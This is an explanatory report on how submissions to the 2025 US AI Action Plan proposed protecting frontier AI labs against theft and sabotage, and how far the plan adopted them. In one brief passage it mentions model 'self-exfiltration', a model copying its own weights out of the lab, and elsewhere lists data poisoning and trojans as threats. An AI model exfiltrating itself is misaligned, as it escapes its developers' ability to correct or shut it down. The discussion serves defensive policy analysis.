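# Lab security proposals in submissions to the 2025 US AI Action Plan, and what the plan adopted

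## The request, the submissions and the plan

The second Trump administration published *America's AI Action Plan* on 23 July 2025, five and a half months after asking the public what it should contain. The plan sets out what federal agencies should do about artificial intelligence. Companies, universities, think tanks and private citizens sent in proposals, some of which asked the government to help with lab security, which means protecting frontier labs (the companies that train the most capable AI models) against theft, spying and sabotage.

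### From the executive order to the plan

The process began on 23 January 2025, when President Trump signed Executive Order 14179 three days after taking office. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), gave his advisers on science, on AI and cryptocurrency, and on national security 180 days to write a plan to sustain American "global AI dominance". The two-page order contains nothing on the security of AI companies.

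The Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which advises the president on science, ran the consultation. NITRD, a federal office that coordinates computing research, issued the request for information on OSTP's behalf. The request appeared on 6 February as the National Science Foundation's *Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2025). Anyone could respond until 15 March, and each person or institution could submit one response of at most 15 pages.

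The request lists about twenty topics, from chips and energy to export controls, but not theft of AI models. The closest entry is data security during development and deployment, with "security against AI model attacks" in brackets. Respondents could also raise any other relevant subject, and OSTP encouraged them to suggest concrete actions. They had to leave out confidential information, so a lab that wanted help against spies could not describe the weaknesses in its own defences. They also had to agree that the government might reuse their text without attribution.

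In April the White House released the submissions. The official archive page, NITRD's *Comments Received in Response to: Request for Information*, gives the total as 10,068, after staff removed duplicates and entries that did not answer the request.

The plan came out 181 days after the order. It runs to 28 pages, including the cover and blank pages, and has three pillars: innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. The pillars have thirty headings in total, each followed by a paragraph or two of argument and a bulleted list of "Recommended Policy Actions". The law firm Katten's *White House Reveals AI Action Plan* puts the number of actions at over 90. A typical action names the agencies that should lead and describes the task in a sentence or two.

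The plan deals directly with lab security under only one heading, "Protect Commercial and Government AI Innovations", which is in the first pillar and contains a single action. Other actions relevant to the labs, on data centre standards, threat warnings and tests of frontier models, are in the second and third pillars.

### What an action can compel

A statute is the federal government's strongest instrument because Congress can use it to impose duties on private companies and provide money. An executive order binds only the executive branch. Order 14179, for example, requires the three advisers to deliver a plan within 180 days and the budget director to revise two existing memoranda within 60. Agencies must carry out the order within existing law and "subject to the availability of appropriations", and nobody gains a right to enforce it in court. A later president can also cancel an order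 at will, as Trump did with his predecessor's main order on AI on the day he took office.

An agency can ignore an action in the plan without breaking the law. The order that requested the plan required three advisers to write it, but did not require any agency to carry it out. The introduction carries the names of those advisers, Michael Kratsios, David Sacks and Marco Rubio, and not the president's. The White House calls the plan's contents "policy recommendations", and a law firm's summary, *White House releases "America's AI Action Plan"*, calls them "nonbinding policy goals". The White House released three executive orders alongside the plan, as the AI Law Wiki's *America's AI Action Plan* notes, but the plan is not one of them. The plan also gives frontier labs no new duties. AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), an entry in an archive of AI laws and policies, classes it as a document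 that applies primarily to the government.

The plan's actions that affect the security of models, labs and data centres have no deadline or stated funding. Katten's summary gives the most precise timing, with the administration acting "in the coming weeks and months". Some of these actions, such as the one on passing known AI vulnerabilities from federal agencies to companies, have no lead agency.

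The plan's chapter on biosecurity is worded more firmly than its actions on protecting the labs. In that chapter, the White House wants to require every institution with federal research funding to buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from providers that screen their orders and customers, and it wants mechanisms to enforce that rule rather than relying on voluntary attestation. None of the lab security actions has an enforcement mechanism. They could still have an effect, since agencies take their priorities from the White House and can turn a recommendation into a standard, an agreement or a budget request, but the agencies have yet to do any of that work.

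### What a thief gets with the weights

Much of the argument about lab security concerns model weights. A current AI model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and an architecture, the scheme for combining those numbers with an input to produce an output. Training adjusts the weights repeatedly until the outputs are good. The trained weights contain what the lab has learned from its data about language, code or chemistry, and they are stored in a file, so anyone who copies the file has the model.

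*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the nonprofit research organization RAND, explains why this file deserves the most protection. Nearly everything expensive about a model ends up in it. RAND cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and almost $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and a rival starting from nothing would also need the data and the lab's unpublished improvements to the training method. A thief would need only the model's architecture and the computing power to run it. RAND put the cost of that computing power at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words), so the $78 million spent on training GPT-4 would pay for more than 15 trillion tokens. The architecture is small enough for an engineer to memorize, and a thief might be able to work it out from the structure of the weights anyway. These are 2024 estimates for models that are now old, but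 the argument rests on the enormous gap between the cost of training a model and the cost of running it.

A lab also cannot control a stolen copy of its model. Its staff can watch for abuse, block requests and close accounts only while the model runs on the lab's own servers, and they cannot recall a copy once it is stolen. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, citing press reports about models from Meta and the French company Mistral.

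The weights of a frontier model take up terabytes, so a lab can notice or slow their removal more easily than the removal of a document. Most employees who work with a model never need to read the weights, and the lab can give them an interface that runs the model without letting them copy it.

AI labs face threats beyond the theft of model weights, including sabotage and the theft of training data or source code, which RAND's 2024 report does not cover. In July 2026, RAND published *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, on the methods and design know-how that make models better. These insights are spread over code, messages, experiments and people's memories, and some can leak in a short conversation. Stealing them helps a rival train its own models, while stealing weights gives it one finished model.

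### RAND's five security levels

Policy writers mostly use the scale from RAND's 2024 report to describe how well a lab protects its model weights. Its five levels, SL1 to SL5, correspond to five classes of attacker. RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts, including government security specialists and senior staff of frontier companies, and listed 38 ways to get at weights, such as unpatched software, bribery, bugged equipment and an armed break-in. With the experts' help, they then estimated, on a scale from 1 to 5, how likely each class of attacker was to succeed with each method. They assigned each countermeasure to the lowest level whose attackers had a realistic chance of succeeding with the method it counters. The levels are cumulative, so a lab at SL3 also meets the requirements of SL1 and SL2.

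| Level | What the system should withstand | Who such attackers are |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts | Hobbyists, and experienced hackers who fire off attacks at no particular target |
| SL2 | Most opportunistic attacks by professionals | Individual professional hackers, and capable groups making a moderate effort |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Leading criminal groups, well-funded terrorists, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
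| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | State-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies, able to mount over 100 such operations a year |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | The strongest states, on the rare occasions when they commit their best teams and tools |

SL1 is ordinary good practice, such as multifactor login and a reputable cloud provider. At SL2 the lab applies industry best practices everywhere and keeps the weights on servers, never on laptops. SL3 is the first level to address insider threats, meaning harm by people with legitimate access. The lab reduces the number of people who can reach the weights, requires them to use interfaces that resist copying, and hires an elite outside team to attack its systems. At SL4 much of the protection is in hardware. The lab isolates the storage, caps how fast data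 can physically leave it, and uses confidential computing where available, so that data and weights stay encrypted in memory even while the chips process them.

The line between SL3 and SL4 roughly separates criminals from states, and RAND's evidence is weaker above it. The experts agreed fairly well about what lesser attackers can do but much less about the strongest ones, whose operations mostly stay secret. RAND also explicitly presented its lists of measures as a starting point for security teams, not as a standard for labs to comply with. A standard for the top level is now in development. Its first version, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), was published in May 2026 and is meant to protect against attackers with "expertise years ahead of the public state of the art".

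### Where the labs stand

The Institute for Progress (IFP, 2025), a Washington think tank for innovation policy, told the White House in its submission of 15 March 2025 that SL4 did not exist in practice "at a single AI training data center". IFP described no audit behind this claim. It also reported that confidential computing worked for a single rack of the newest Nvidia chips but was not yet robust enough for a whole cluster, which makes the claim easier to believe, since training a frontier model takes a whole cluster. IFP thought that an SL4 data centre was likely achievable within a few years, given targeted investment.

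More than a year later, lab security had improved somewhat. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 essay, puts frontier AI companies at broadly SL3. By then Anthropic had adopted some SL4 measures. For instance, it allowed only approved programs to run and limited the flow of outgoing data, although it set that limit in the network, while RAND's SL4 calls for one in hardware. OpenAI may have been taking similar steps but had published less about them.

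This is one commentator's reading of company documents and press reports, and no inspector has confirmed it. The essay also reports two incidents that cast doubt on it. In April 2026, an unauthorized group used a contractor's access to reach Anthropic's Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking skills, on the day Anthropic opened it to a limited set of users. A few weeks earlier, the company had accidentally exposed the source code of its programming tool, Claude Code. As the essay reports them, neither incident involved the loss of model weights. But SL3 should stop outsiders who get in through a contractor's access, so "broadly SL3" is probably a generous grade.

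Nobody claims that any lab has reached SL5, the top of the scale. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the page of a project to make SL5 attainable for American labs, puts current best practice below that level. The task force expects that, on the default path, the labs will still fall short when AI systems begin to automate AI research, which is when a stolen model would be worth most.

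### Three grades of adoption

Each proposal can be given one of three grades. *Adopted* means that the plan contains the requested action for the labs the proposer had in mind. *Adopted with a different scope* means that the plan contains a similar action, but for other beneficiaries or in a weaker form. *Left out* means that the plan contains no such action. A grade measures the overlap between the proposal and the plan, but doesn't prove that the White House got the idea from the submission.

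In its submission, IFP asked the Department of Defense to build and run a pilot AI cluster at SL4, to try out security measures and learn which of them work. The plan does not include a pilot cluster. Under the heading "Build High-Security Data Centers for Military and Intelligence Community Usage", it calls for new technical standards for such data centres, with the Department of Defense among the leaders and industry as a partner. The aim is close to IFP's, because the White House wants these data centres to resist "the most determined and capable nation-state actors". But writing a standard is a much weaker step than building a cluster and having people attack it.

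The grade is therefore *adopted with a different scope*. This middle grade fits better than *left out*, even though the action puts nobody in charge of building anything. IFP wanted the cluster mainly to find out what good security for large AI systems looks like in practice, and whoever writes a standard for high-security AI data centres will have to answer the same question, though with less information.

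## Who asked for better lab security, and why

The frontier labs differed widely in how much help they asked for. Anthropic (2025) made lab security a major theme of its submission, dated 6 March 2025. One of the three headings in its national security chapter is "Dramatically improve the security of U.S. frontier labs". The eight requests under it range from classified channels for threat warnings to new security standards for the clusters that train and run AI models. None would directly oblige a lab to do anything, though a lab that sells to the government might have to meet security conditions in its contracts. In its discussion of energy, Anthropic also warned that labs short of power at home might move their work or model weights to countries with cheap electricity, where foreign powers could more easily steal or disrupt them.

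OpenAI (2025) followed a week later with a 15-page submission that had no section on lab security. Its headings cover state laws, export controls, copyright, infrastructure and government use of AI. In one bullet point of a proposal for a voluntary partnership with the government, OpenAI asked for classified intelligence on threats from foreign states, giving Chinese economic espionage as the example. It mentioned the theft of model weights only when discussing data centres abroad. It wanted friendly countries to have easy access to American chips, and suggested that in return their data centres meet requirements on cybersecurity, personnel and the protection of weights. For data centres at home, it suggested only in general terms that allies agree on common standards to safeguard them. It also wanted companies that joined the partnership to be exempt from state rules on "frontier model security",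 such as those in the California bill SB 1047.

Lab security takes up one paragraph of the 12 pages in Google's *Response to the National Science Foundation’s and Office of Science & Technology* (2025). The company suggested joint research with the government on the security of data centres and chips, and said that wider sharing of threat information would help expose attacks on AI. It did not mention stolen weights, and its concerns over secrets getting out related to legally required disclosure. It opposed rules that would make developers reveal trade secrets or show adversaries how to get around their protections, and warned that foreign patent holders could use lawsuits to force the release of sensitive technical information.

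The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Response* (2025) makes no request about theft or sabotage. The forum, a nonprofit whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, asked for better ways of measuring AI risks, for international standards and for government facilities where experts can test models. The omission is a little odd, since the forum runs its own programme on securing frontier models. Its members may have preferred to handle the matter among themselves, or they may not have agreed on what to ask for.

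The technology companies mostly asked for things other than lab security. Axios' *How tech is weighing in on Trump 2.0's AI stance* (13 March 2025) listed the themes their submissions shared: balanced export controls, a federal override of state AI laws, research funding, permissive copyright rules and infrastructure. *America crafts an AI action plan*, a column in the newsletter Platformer, interprets Anthropic's submission as a response to Vice President Vance, who had told a summit in Paris that nobody would win the AI future by "hand-wringing about safety". The columnist, who disclosed that his boyfriend works at Anthropic, thought the company had put its concerns about AI risk into the language of national security. Theft by a foreign power is easier to describe in those terms than most AI risks are.

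Two think tanks, the Institute for Progress (IFP) and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), gave lab security at least as much weight as Anthropic did. IFP raised theft and sabotage in the second paragraph of its first section, before making any proposals, and returned to them when it asked for research on tamper-resistant chips and for the pilot SL4 cluster. In its *Response to OSTP RFI on AI Action Plan* (2025), IAPS named three threats to private AI companies: model theft, data poisoning (planting harmful examples in the training data) and trojans (hidden behaviours that an attacker builds into a model). It wanted protection for algorithms and training data as well as weights, and aimed for security as high as SL5.

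| Submitter | Type | Theft or sabotage raised? | How prominently |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Developer | Theft throughout; disruption only for data centres abroad | A section of its own, with eight requests |
| IFP | Think tank | Both | In the opening argument, then again under research |
| IAPS | Think tank | Both | One of three parts of its first goal |
| OpenAI | Developer | Espionage in general; theft of weights only for data centres abroad | One bullet point and some conditions on exports |
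| Google | Developer | Neither by name, only "security threats to AI" | One paragraph |
| Frontier Model Forum | Industry body | Neither | Left out |

The submitters who cared most about lab security also wanted the strictest controls on chips. Anthropic, IFP and IAPS all asked the government to restrict sales of the H20, which Nvidia designed for the Chinese market to comply with existing rules. Google complained that the export rules burdened American cloud companies. Six submissions are too few to prove a pattern, but the link makes sense because the argument for guarding the labs depends partly on the argument for withholding chips.

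### One stolen model and the chip controls

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of the most powerful AI chips to China to slow Chinese AI development. Anthropic argued that theft gets around these restrictions, because a country that steals a trained model gets the product of chips it was not allowed to buy. It concluded that stealing a single frontier model "could significantly harm the entire export control regime". It added that the controls themselves make the labs a more tempting target, since a country that cannot buy the chips has more reason to steal what they produce. IAPS, which like Anthropic wanted stronger export controls, also said that the controls make theft more tempting.

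The argument is right about training, but a stolen model still needs chips to run. IAPS cited an estimate that AI companies use 60 to 80% of their computing power to serve users, and inferred that a country short of chips has to choose between research and deployment. A thief in that country would face the same choice. It could not offer the stolen model to hundreds of millions of people, but it could run the model for a few demanding jobs, such as planning cyberattacks, because these would take little computing power. Chip controls would therefore keep limiting the country's economic use of the model long after they stopped limiting its use by spies. IFP wanted the H20 restricted for a related reason. The chip is worse than Nvidia's H100 at initial training but about 20% faster at running models.

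A thief also gains more the further behind it is. In March 2025, IAPS estimated that Chinese developers were about six months behind the leading American ones. On that estimate, one theft would have saved them roughly six months, and the stolen model would have lost much of its value once the next generation came out. Repeated thefts would be far worse, because they could keep the gap near zero for as long as the labs remained vulnerable.

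Anthropic expected "powerful AI", meaning systems that match the intellectual ability of Nobel Prize winners in most fields and can work alone for days or weeks, as early as late 2026 or 2027. A stolen system of that kind could do research for the thief, including research on its successor, so its value would not fade so quickly. The claim that one theft could "significantly harm the entire export control regime" was an overstatement for the models of early 2025. It becomes more plausible the closer a model comes to doing AI research by itself, though even then the thief would need chips for the experiments.

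### Why labs in a race might underinvest

Anthropic explained why the country should care about theft, but not why the labs would fail to prevent it on their own. IFP accepted that the leading developers take national security risks seriously, but said that they are "locked in a race with each other", and that a lab that spends enough to keep out China's best state-backed hackers risks falling behind its rivals. IFP called this a "clear market failure", a situation in which everyone acts sensibly and the result is still worse than it could be.

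Suppose that better security lowers the chance of a theft by *p* and costs a lab *c*, including what it loses by falling behind competitors. Let *L* be the lab's own loss from a theft, and *N* the further loss to the country. The lab gains from the investment only if *p* × *L* is greater than *c*, whereas the country gains if *p* × (*L* + *N*) is greater than *c*. When *c* lies between these two amounts, the investment benefits the country but not the lab, so the lab has reason not to make it. Competition makes this more likely because it raises *c* for any lab that acts alone. If every lab had to make the same investment, none would fall behind the others, and *c* would shrink to the direct expense.

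That is why IFP wanted the government to attach security commitments to benefits such as faster permits and financing for power plants. These benefits also address an objection that the algebra leaves out. If security slows every American lab, none falls behind another, but all of them lose ground to China, which hurts the country too. Under IFP's proposal, quicker construction would make up for some of the speed the labs lost to security.

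IFP estimated none of these quantities. Its best evidence was the absence of any SL4 training data centre, but IFP also reported that confidential computing was immature. That is another explanation, since labs can't buy protection that doesn't exist, whatever their incentives. The modest improvement in the labs' security by 2026 also counts somewhat against the argument, because it suggests that labs make some improvements out of self-interest.

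*L* is also large. Anthropic valued individual AI systems in the high billions of dollars, so labs have a strong reason to protect them. But the lab's loss depends on who the thief is. A competitor who steals a model and sells access to it takes the lab's customers. An intelligence service that keeps the model for hacking or weapons research takes no customers, and the lab may never find out. So the market failure is probably worst for theft by states, where *N* is largest compared with *L*, and much smaller for ordinary crime. IFP's argument is strongest for theft by states, which is the case IFP had in mind.

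The submissions offer weak evidence in IFP's favour. OpenAI and Google, two competitors in the AI race, asked for little on lab security and a great deal on speed. But the submissions were public, and a lab might not want to draw attention to its own defences.

### Attackers too strong for any company

IAPS wrote that the operations of state hackers and spies are growing more common and more capable, "potentially surpassing what even the most well-resourced companies can effectively counter alone". It thought that only governments have the legal authority, the intelligence and the ability to coordinate across industries needed to protect against such attackers.

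This has different consequences from IFP's argument. If labs are able to protect themselves but unwilling to pay for it, the government should change their incentives, and sending them intelligence reports will achieve little. If they are willing but unable, they need warnings, expertise and technology, and stricter conditions will only punish them for failing. Both can be true, and IFP allowed for this by also asking the government to help builders directly with personnel screening, monitoring and penetration testing, in which friendly experts attack a system to find its weak points. Anthropic mostly assumes in its requests that labs are willing but unable, a position one would expect a lab to take.

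RAND's scale broadly supports IAPS, since nobody claims that any lab has reached SL5. But RAND's evidence is weakest for the attackers SL5 is meant to stop, so IAPS was right to qualify its claim with "potentially". IAPS makes a stronger case about what companies lack than about what governments can deliver. A company cannot intercept a foreign intelligence service's communications or arrest its agents, but a government partnership doesn't guarantee safety. IFP cited Salt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking campaign against American telephone companies, as proof that critical infrastructure is vulnerable to states. The hackers got in even though communications had long been officially designated a critical infrastructure sector, with a federal agency assigned to help protect it. IAPS wanted the same kind of designation for AI.

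None of the three submitters said much about how often theft happens. IFP stated that foreign nationals had already stolen trade secrets from leading AI labs, but it didn't describe a case. Anthropic and IAPS treated the threat as obvious. This is probably partly because responses could not include confidential information. The submitters instead based their arguments on the value of the target and the known abilities of the attackers.

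### Open models

Many submitters wanted more models whose weights anyone could download. According to Washington Technology's *National AI Action plan should expand open-source offerings, respondents say* (2025), a "multitude" of respondents, from companies to academic bodies, praised open-source AI. Stanford's AI institute, HAI (2025), put "open innovation" first among its four priorities. The AI Alliance wanted federal agencies to favour open-source models in their own work.

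Hugging Face runs a very widely used platform for sharing AI models. Its *AI Policy @🤗* (2025), a summary of its submission, draws on the company's experience to argue that open systems and open science make AI more efficient, help people adopt it reliably and let it meet "the highest standards of security". Hugging Face means the security of the technology people use, whereas Anthropic's section on the labs is about keeping the technology out of the wrong hands. A company can pursue both aims. Once it publishes a model's weights, there is nothing left to steal in that model, and it can still keep the next model's weights secure.

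Several submitters asked for both better lab security and support for open models. OpenAI called the choice between open and closed models a false one. IFP proposed cash prizes and free hosting for American open models, but made an exception for models that give attackers a big advantage in areas such as hacking and biotechnology. It wanted those models kept from adversaries. The dispute starts with that exception, because somebody has to decide which models it covers, and a developer of an open model loses its whole method of distribution if its model is covered.

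For this reason the conflict is over export controls on weights. Anthropic asked for "appropriate export restrictions on certain model weights" in the section just before the one on lab security. Meta, whose Llama models are free to download, spent most of its submission arguing against such controls, Platformer reported. Meta wrote that export controls on open models "would take the U.S. out of that race" and let Chinese companies such as DeepSeek set the global standard. IBM, according to Axios, asked the government to control hardware, "not AI model weights". Neither objection applies to measures such as security clearances for lab staff or better defences for data centres.

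Anthropic's argument about theft still counts against open models to some extent, whether or not the company meant it to. If theft is harmful because it gives an adversary the product of restricted chips, then an open release does the same harm legally. Platformer mentioned, for example, that researchers had used Llama to build applications for the Chinese military. The arguments from IFP and IAPS do not have this consequence, since they concern only models that a developer is trying to protect. Anthropic could reply that it cares about the most capable models, and that open models usually trail behind them. In that case the theft of a model no better than the open ones would hardly matter either, and only models more capable than any the public can download would need protection.

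### Civil liberties, reliability and foreign talent

The Center for Democracy and Technology, a nonprofit that defends civil liberties online, had quite different priorities. It wanted the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, to keep developing voluntary standards for managing AI risks, and it listed six good practices for federal agencies that use AI. The center's *CDT Comments on AI Action Plan* (2025) sets out these priorities, and Tech Policy Press' *How Tech and Civil Society Are Nudging Trump on AI Policy* covers them more briefly.

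These requests are compatible with protecting the labs, but they compete with it for the same staff. Anthropic asked NIST for security standards for AI clusters, standards for confidential computing and tests of what powerful models can do. IAPS wanted NIST to write standards for model weights, AI agents and reliability, and to update the national database of software vulnerabilities. With a limited staff, NIST would have to put some of this work ahead of the rest, and the submitters did not discuss the order.

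Lab security could conflict more directly with civil liberties over threat sharing. Anthropic wanted labs and intelligence agencies to exchange observations of "malicious use of models" as well as warnings about hackers. Labs see malicious use in their customers' conversations, so the exchange could give intelligence agencies private conversations unless someone limits what labs may pass on. Anthropic did not mention such limits in its request. Warnings sent only from the government to labs would be much less of a problem.

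Other groups were more worried about how AI systems behave than about who might steal them. The Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group, warned in its *Response to OSTP RFI* (2025) that today's AI is "fundamentally insecure and unreliable". Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2025) wanted powerful systems to be reliable and to "stay under human control". Better security does not make a model reliable, but it does help with control, since a developer whose only copy of a model is stolen can no longer correct it or switch it off. IAPS's list of research on protecting models also includes preventing "self-exfiltration", where a model copies its own weights out of the lab. A limit on how much data can leave the servers would work against both a thief and such a model.

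The sharpest tension may be within IFP's own submission, between its proposals on immigration and on security. IFP wanted to bring many more foreign AI experts to the United States, and asked for faster visas and a programme to recruit global talent. It noted that most researchers with AI doctorates in the country were born abroad and that immigrants founded 66% of the top AI startups. But it also cited thefts by foreign nationals to show that securing data centres was urgent. The two positions are compatible if labs can screen staff well and limit what each employee can access, as RAND recommends from SL3 upwards. However, strict screening by nationality would shrink the pool of people that IFP wanted to enlarge. IFP mentioned personnel screening in its section on data centres but not in its section on talent.

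### What IFP's database can count

IFP also built a database of what other respondents had asked for. According to the Open Source Initiative, one of the respondents, the first release covered 33 submissions, and IFP extended it to all 10,068 after the White House published the archive. Digital Government Hub's *AI Action Plan Database* (2025) reports that it contains more than 4,700 recommendations, sorted by topic, type of organization and the agency that would have to act. IFP wrote in its introduction, quoted by The Living Library, "We used AI to extract recommendations from each submission, and to tag them". IFP presented the database as an experiment and hoped that such tools would take over some of the reading in policy work, so that people could spend more time choosing and carrying out good ideas.

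The database holds fewer than one recommendation for every two submissions, so unless it merges similar requests, more than half of the submissions contributed none. Organizations supplied many of the recommendations. For instance, the Open Source Initiative's joint comment with another foundation supplied three, including one to encourage the development and use of open-source AI. Just Security named respondents as varied as Business Roundtable, a business lobby, and the News/Media Alliance, which represents publishers.

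Lab security proposals are hard to count in such a collection. The topics Digital Government Hub mentions include infrastructure, standards, open source, procurement and national security, and Anthropic's eight requests could fall under at least three of them, so a search under one heading would miss some. OpenAI's bullet on threat intelligence is even harder to classify, because it covers hacking, biological weapons and Chinese espionage in one sentence. A reader might or might not count it as lab security, and a language model has to make the same choice thousands of times. The total for any narrow subject therefore depends heavily on how the model classifies borderline cases.

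Even a perfect count would give every recommendation the same weight. Google's sentence about threat sharing would count as much as Anthropic's request for classified channels, though Anthropic devoted a section to the subject and Google did not. The count also leaves out how many people supported each submission. Platformer reported that more than 400 Hollywood figures signed a single submission against weakening copyright, which counts as one of the 10,068. IFP also made a submission and has firm views on lab security, so its categories are worth checking against the original texts, which are all in the public archive.

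## The plan's one action on protecting AI developers

The only action under "Protect Commercial and Government AI Innovations" is for several agencies to collaborate with "leading American AI developers" so that the private sector can "actively protect AI innovations from security risks". The plan lists these risks as hackers, insider threats "and others".

Four other headings in the plan also have a single action, so the number alone doesn't show that the White House cared little about the subject. The content of the action is more informative. Under "Plug Loopholes in Existing Semiconductor Manufacturing Export Controls", for example, the only action is for the Department of Commerce to write new controls on the components of chip-making machines. Anyone can check later whether Commerce has written them, but the action on AI developers is much harder to check.

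### Who leads, and who does the protecting

The plan names the Department of Defense, the Department of Homeland Security, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and "other appropriate members of the IC", or intelligence community, to lead the action. CAISI is the Commerce Department office that replaced the US AI Safety Institute. The word "other" is imprecise, since CAISI is not an intelligence agency and the two departments belong to the intelligence community only through some of their offices.

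It also doesn't make clear which agencies the White House had in mind. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and defends government networks, would qualify both as an intelligence agency and as part of the Department of Defense. The FBI, which investigates economic espionage, would qualify through its intelligence branch. U.S. Congress' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025), the annual defence law, lists both as elements of the intelligence community. But the action names neither, and it puts no single agency in charge of the others.

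In the short argument above the action, the plan calls it essential for the government to "effectively address security risks to American AI companies, talent, intellectual property, and systems". That wording makes dealing with the risks the government's job, but under the action itself, the companies protect themselves and the agencies help them. This fits the administration's dislike of regulation, and it makes practical sense because only the labs control their own servers and staff. However, the action doesn't require the agencies to check whether their help is working.

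How much the action requires depends on what it means to "enable" a company to protect itself. An agency could hold a briefing or publish a checklist at little expense. At greater expense, it could lend the labs its own hackers to test their defences, vet key employees or pay for new security hardware. The wording covers all of these, and a single meeting with two companies would also satisfy it.

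The plan's action on protecting AI developers does not specify a product, a security standard or a date. Other parts of the plan are more definite. They call for the Department of Homeland Security to "issue and maintain guidance" for companies on weaknesses specific to AI, and for CAISI to convene meetings on AI evaluations at least twice a year.

There is a case for leaving the kind of help open, because the labs have different weaknesses and agencies that had hardly worked with them in 2025 could not have known in advance what help would matter. IFP also wanted the government to assist "flexibly", but it listed what the assistance should include and wanted it offered to everyone who builds, operates or uses advanced AI data centres. The plan tells agencies to work only with leading developers, although a lab's weights may be stored in a cloud company's data centre.

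Anthropic introduced its eight requests on lab security with a general one, that the government should "partner with industry leaders to substantially enhance security protocols at frontier AI laboratories". The plan's action is very close to this, so the grade for the general request is *adopted*. Most of the differences are in the specific measures Anthropic then requested.

### Words missing from the plan

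The plan mentions model weights only in its passage supporting open models, where the White House says that academic research often needs access to a model's weights and training data. It never discusses protecting weights from theft. The terms "security clearance" and "distillation" (copying a model through its answers) do not appear in the plan.

The last of the three principles in the plan's introduction, which apply to the whole plan, is to prevent advanced technologies "from being misused or stolen by malicious actors". The third pillar begins with a similar aim, to stop adversaries "free-riding on our innovation and investment". Neither statement comes with its own action, so preventing misuse and theft depends mostly on the action on AI developers.

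The missing words may not matter much, because "AI innovations" is broader than weights and can include the research methods and training data that IAPS also wanted to protect. The more serious gap is that the action doesn't specify the level of attacker. "Malicious cyber actors" covers everyone from an amateur hacker to a foreign intelligence service, the full range that RAND's security levels SL1 to SL5 are meant to withstand. The White House mentions "nation-state actors" as the threat to withstand only for data centres that serve the military and the intelligence agencies. An agency could do what the action asks by helping the labs against ordinary criminals, while leaving them exposed to the attackers that Anthropic, IFP and IAPS feared most.

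### Security clearances for lab staff

One of Anthropic's eight requests was to "expedite security clearances for industry professionals to aid collaboration". A security clearance lets a person see classified information after the government has investigated their background. Much of what intelligence agencies know about foreign hackers is classified because publishing it would reveal how they learned it. If nobody at a lab has a clearance, the agencies can share only what they are willing to make public, which is often too vague or too late to act on.

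The plan has no action on clearances for people in industry, so the grade is *left out*. This weakens the action on AI developers, because intelligence agencies are among its leaders and would struggle to share their most useful knowledge with people without clearances. Faster clearances would not solve the whole problem, because normally only US citizens can hold them and many researchers at frontier labs come from abroad. But a handful of cleared people in a lab's security team would be enough to receive a warning and change the defences, provided that they can tell their colleagues what to do without telling them why.

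Congress has since made two small changes that could help slightly. Under the first, according to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Joint Explanatory Statement to Accompany the Intelligence Authorization Act*, the Director of National Intelligence must review whether intelligence staff who left in the past five years could keep their access to classified information, and report within 120 days of the law's enactment. If so, a lab could hire these people and use their clearances straight away. This would not help a lab's own engineers, who have never worked for the government.

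The second change concerns the specially approved facilities that are the only places where people can read the most sensitive intelligence. The defence law requires a plan for a system that tracks applications for approval, including how companies with cleared staff could track their own. This is useful to a lab that already has cleared staff, but it doesn't speed up clearances.

### Screening and insider threats

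IFP's offer of help with personnel screening aimed to keep untrustworthy people away from the labs' secrets, unlike Anthropic's request, which was to let trusted lab employees see the government's secrets. IFP named insider threats, hacking and supply chain weaknesses among the ways adversaries could gain access to advanced models.

The plan addresses IFP's proposal only with the words "insider threats". The phrase covers the risk that IFP meant and, for the labs, the people IFP wanted to help. But the plan contains no screening or other measures against insiders. The grade is *adopted with a different scope*, which here means a much weaker form of the proposal.

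The government could help with screening because an agency might know things a lab can't find out, such as whether a foreign intelligence service has approached an applicant or is putting pressure on relatives abroad. If the agency tells the lab, though, the lab may reject someone based on classified information that may be wrong and that the applicant can never see or dispute. If the agency tells the lab nothing, the lab has to guess, and a nervous employer is likely to guess by nationality. IFP did not discuss this problem, which is probably the main reason government screening for private companies is harder than it sounds.

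Screening also happens mostly at hiring, while much of the danger comes later, when an employee falls out with the company or is offered money. Outsiders reached Mythos Preview through a contractor's access, which shows that a lab also has to watch people who are not on its payroll. Limiting what any one person can take is a more reliable approach.

RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (August 2026) proposes 262 security controls to protect model weights against organized cybercrime and insiders. The researchers adapted the controls from a NIST catalogue and matched them to 31 attack methods they considered highly feasible. They think a lab could phase in the controls within six to 12 months.

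RAND did this work on its own initiative and paid for it with gifts, grants and its own income. The project shows that someone could turn the plan's two words into a usable programme within about 13 months, although RAND is not one of the agencies in the action. Controls on weights do less to protect research ideas, which are partly in people's heads, so for these a lab has to rely more on the trustworthiness of its staff.

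### Congress orders guidance from the NSA

In December 2025, five months after the plan came out, Congress gave the NSA a task much more specific than anything in the action. Section 6601 of the U.S. Congress act requires the NSA's director to develop and publish security guidance to defend AI technologies against theft by "nation-state adversaries". The guidance has to do three things:

- identify vulnerabilities in advanced AI, with a focus on theft and sabotage by states;
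- identify the parts of the supply chain and of AI development that would help an adversary most if it got access to them;
- set out strategies for preventing, detecting and recovering from attacks by states.

This fills several gaps in the plan by naming an agency, a product and a class of attacker, and by covering sabotage as well as theft. The director may work with companies voluntarily and may provide computing resources for that work. As in the plan, labs are not required to do anything. A House bill that preceded the final text had called for an "AI security playbook", according to its table of contents as published by U.S. Congress.

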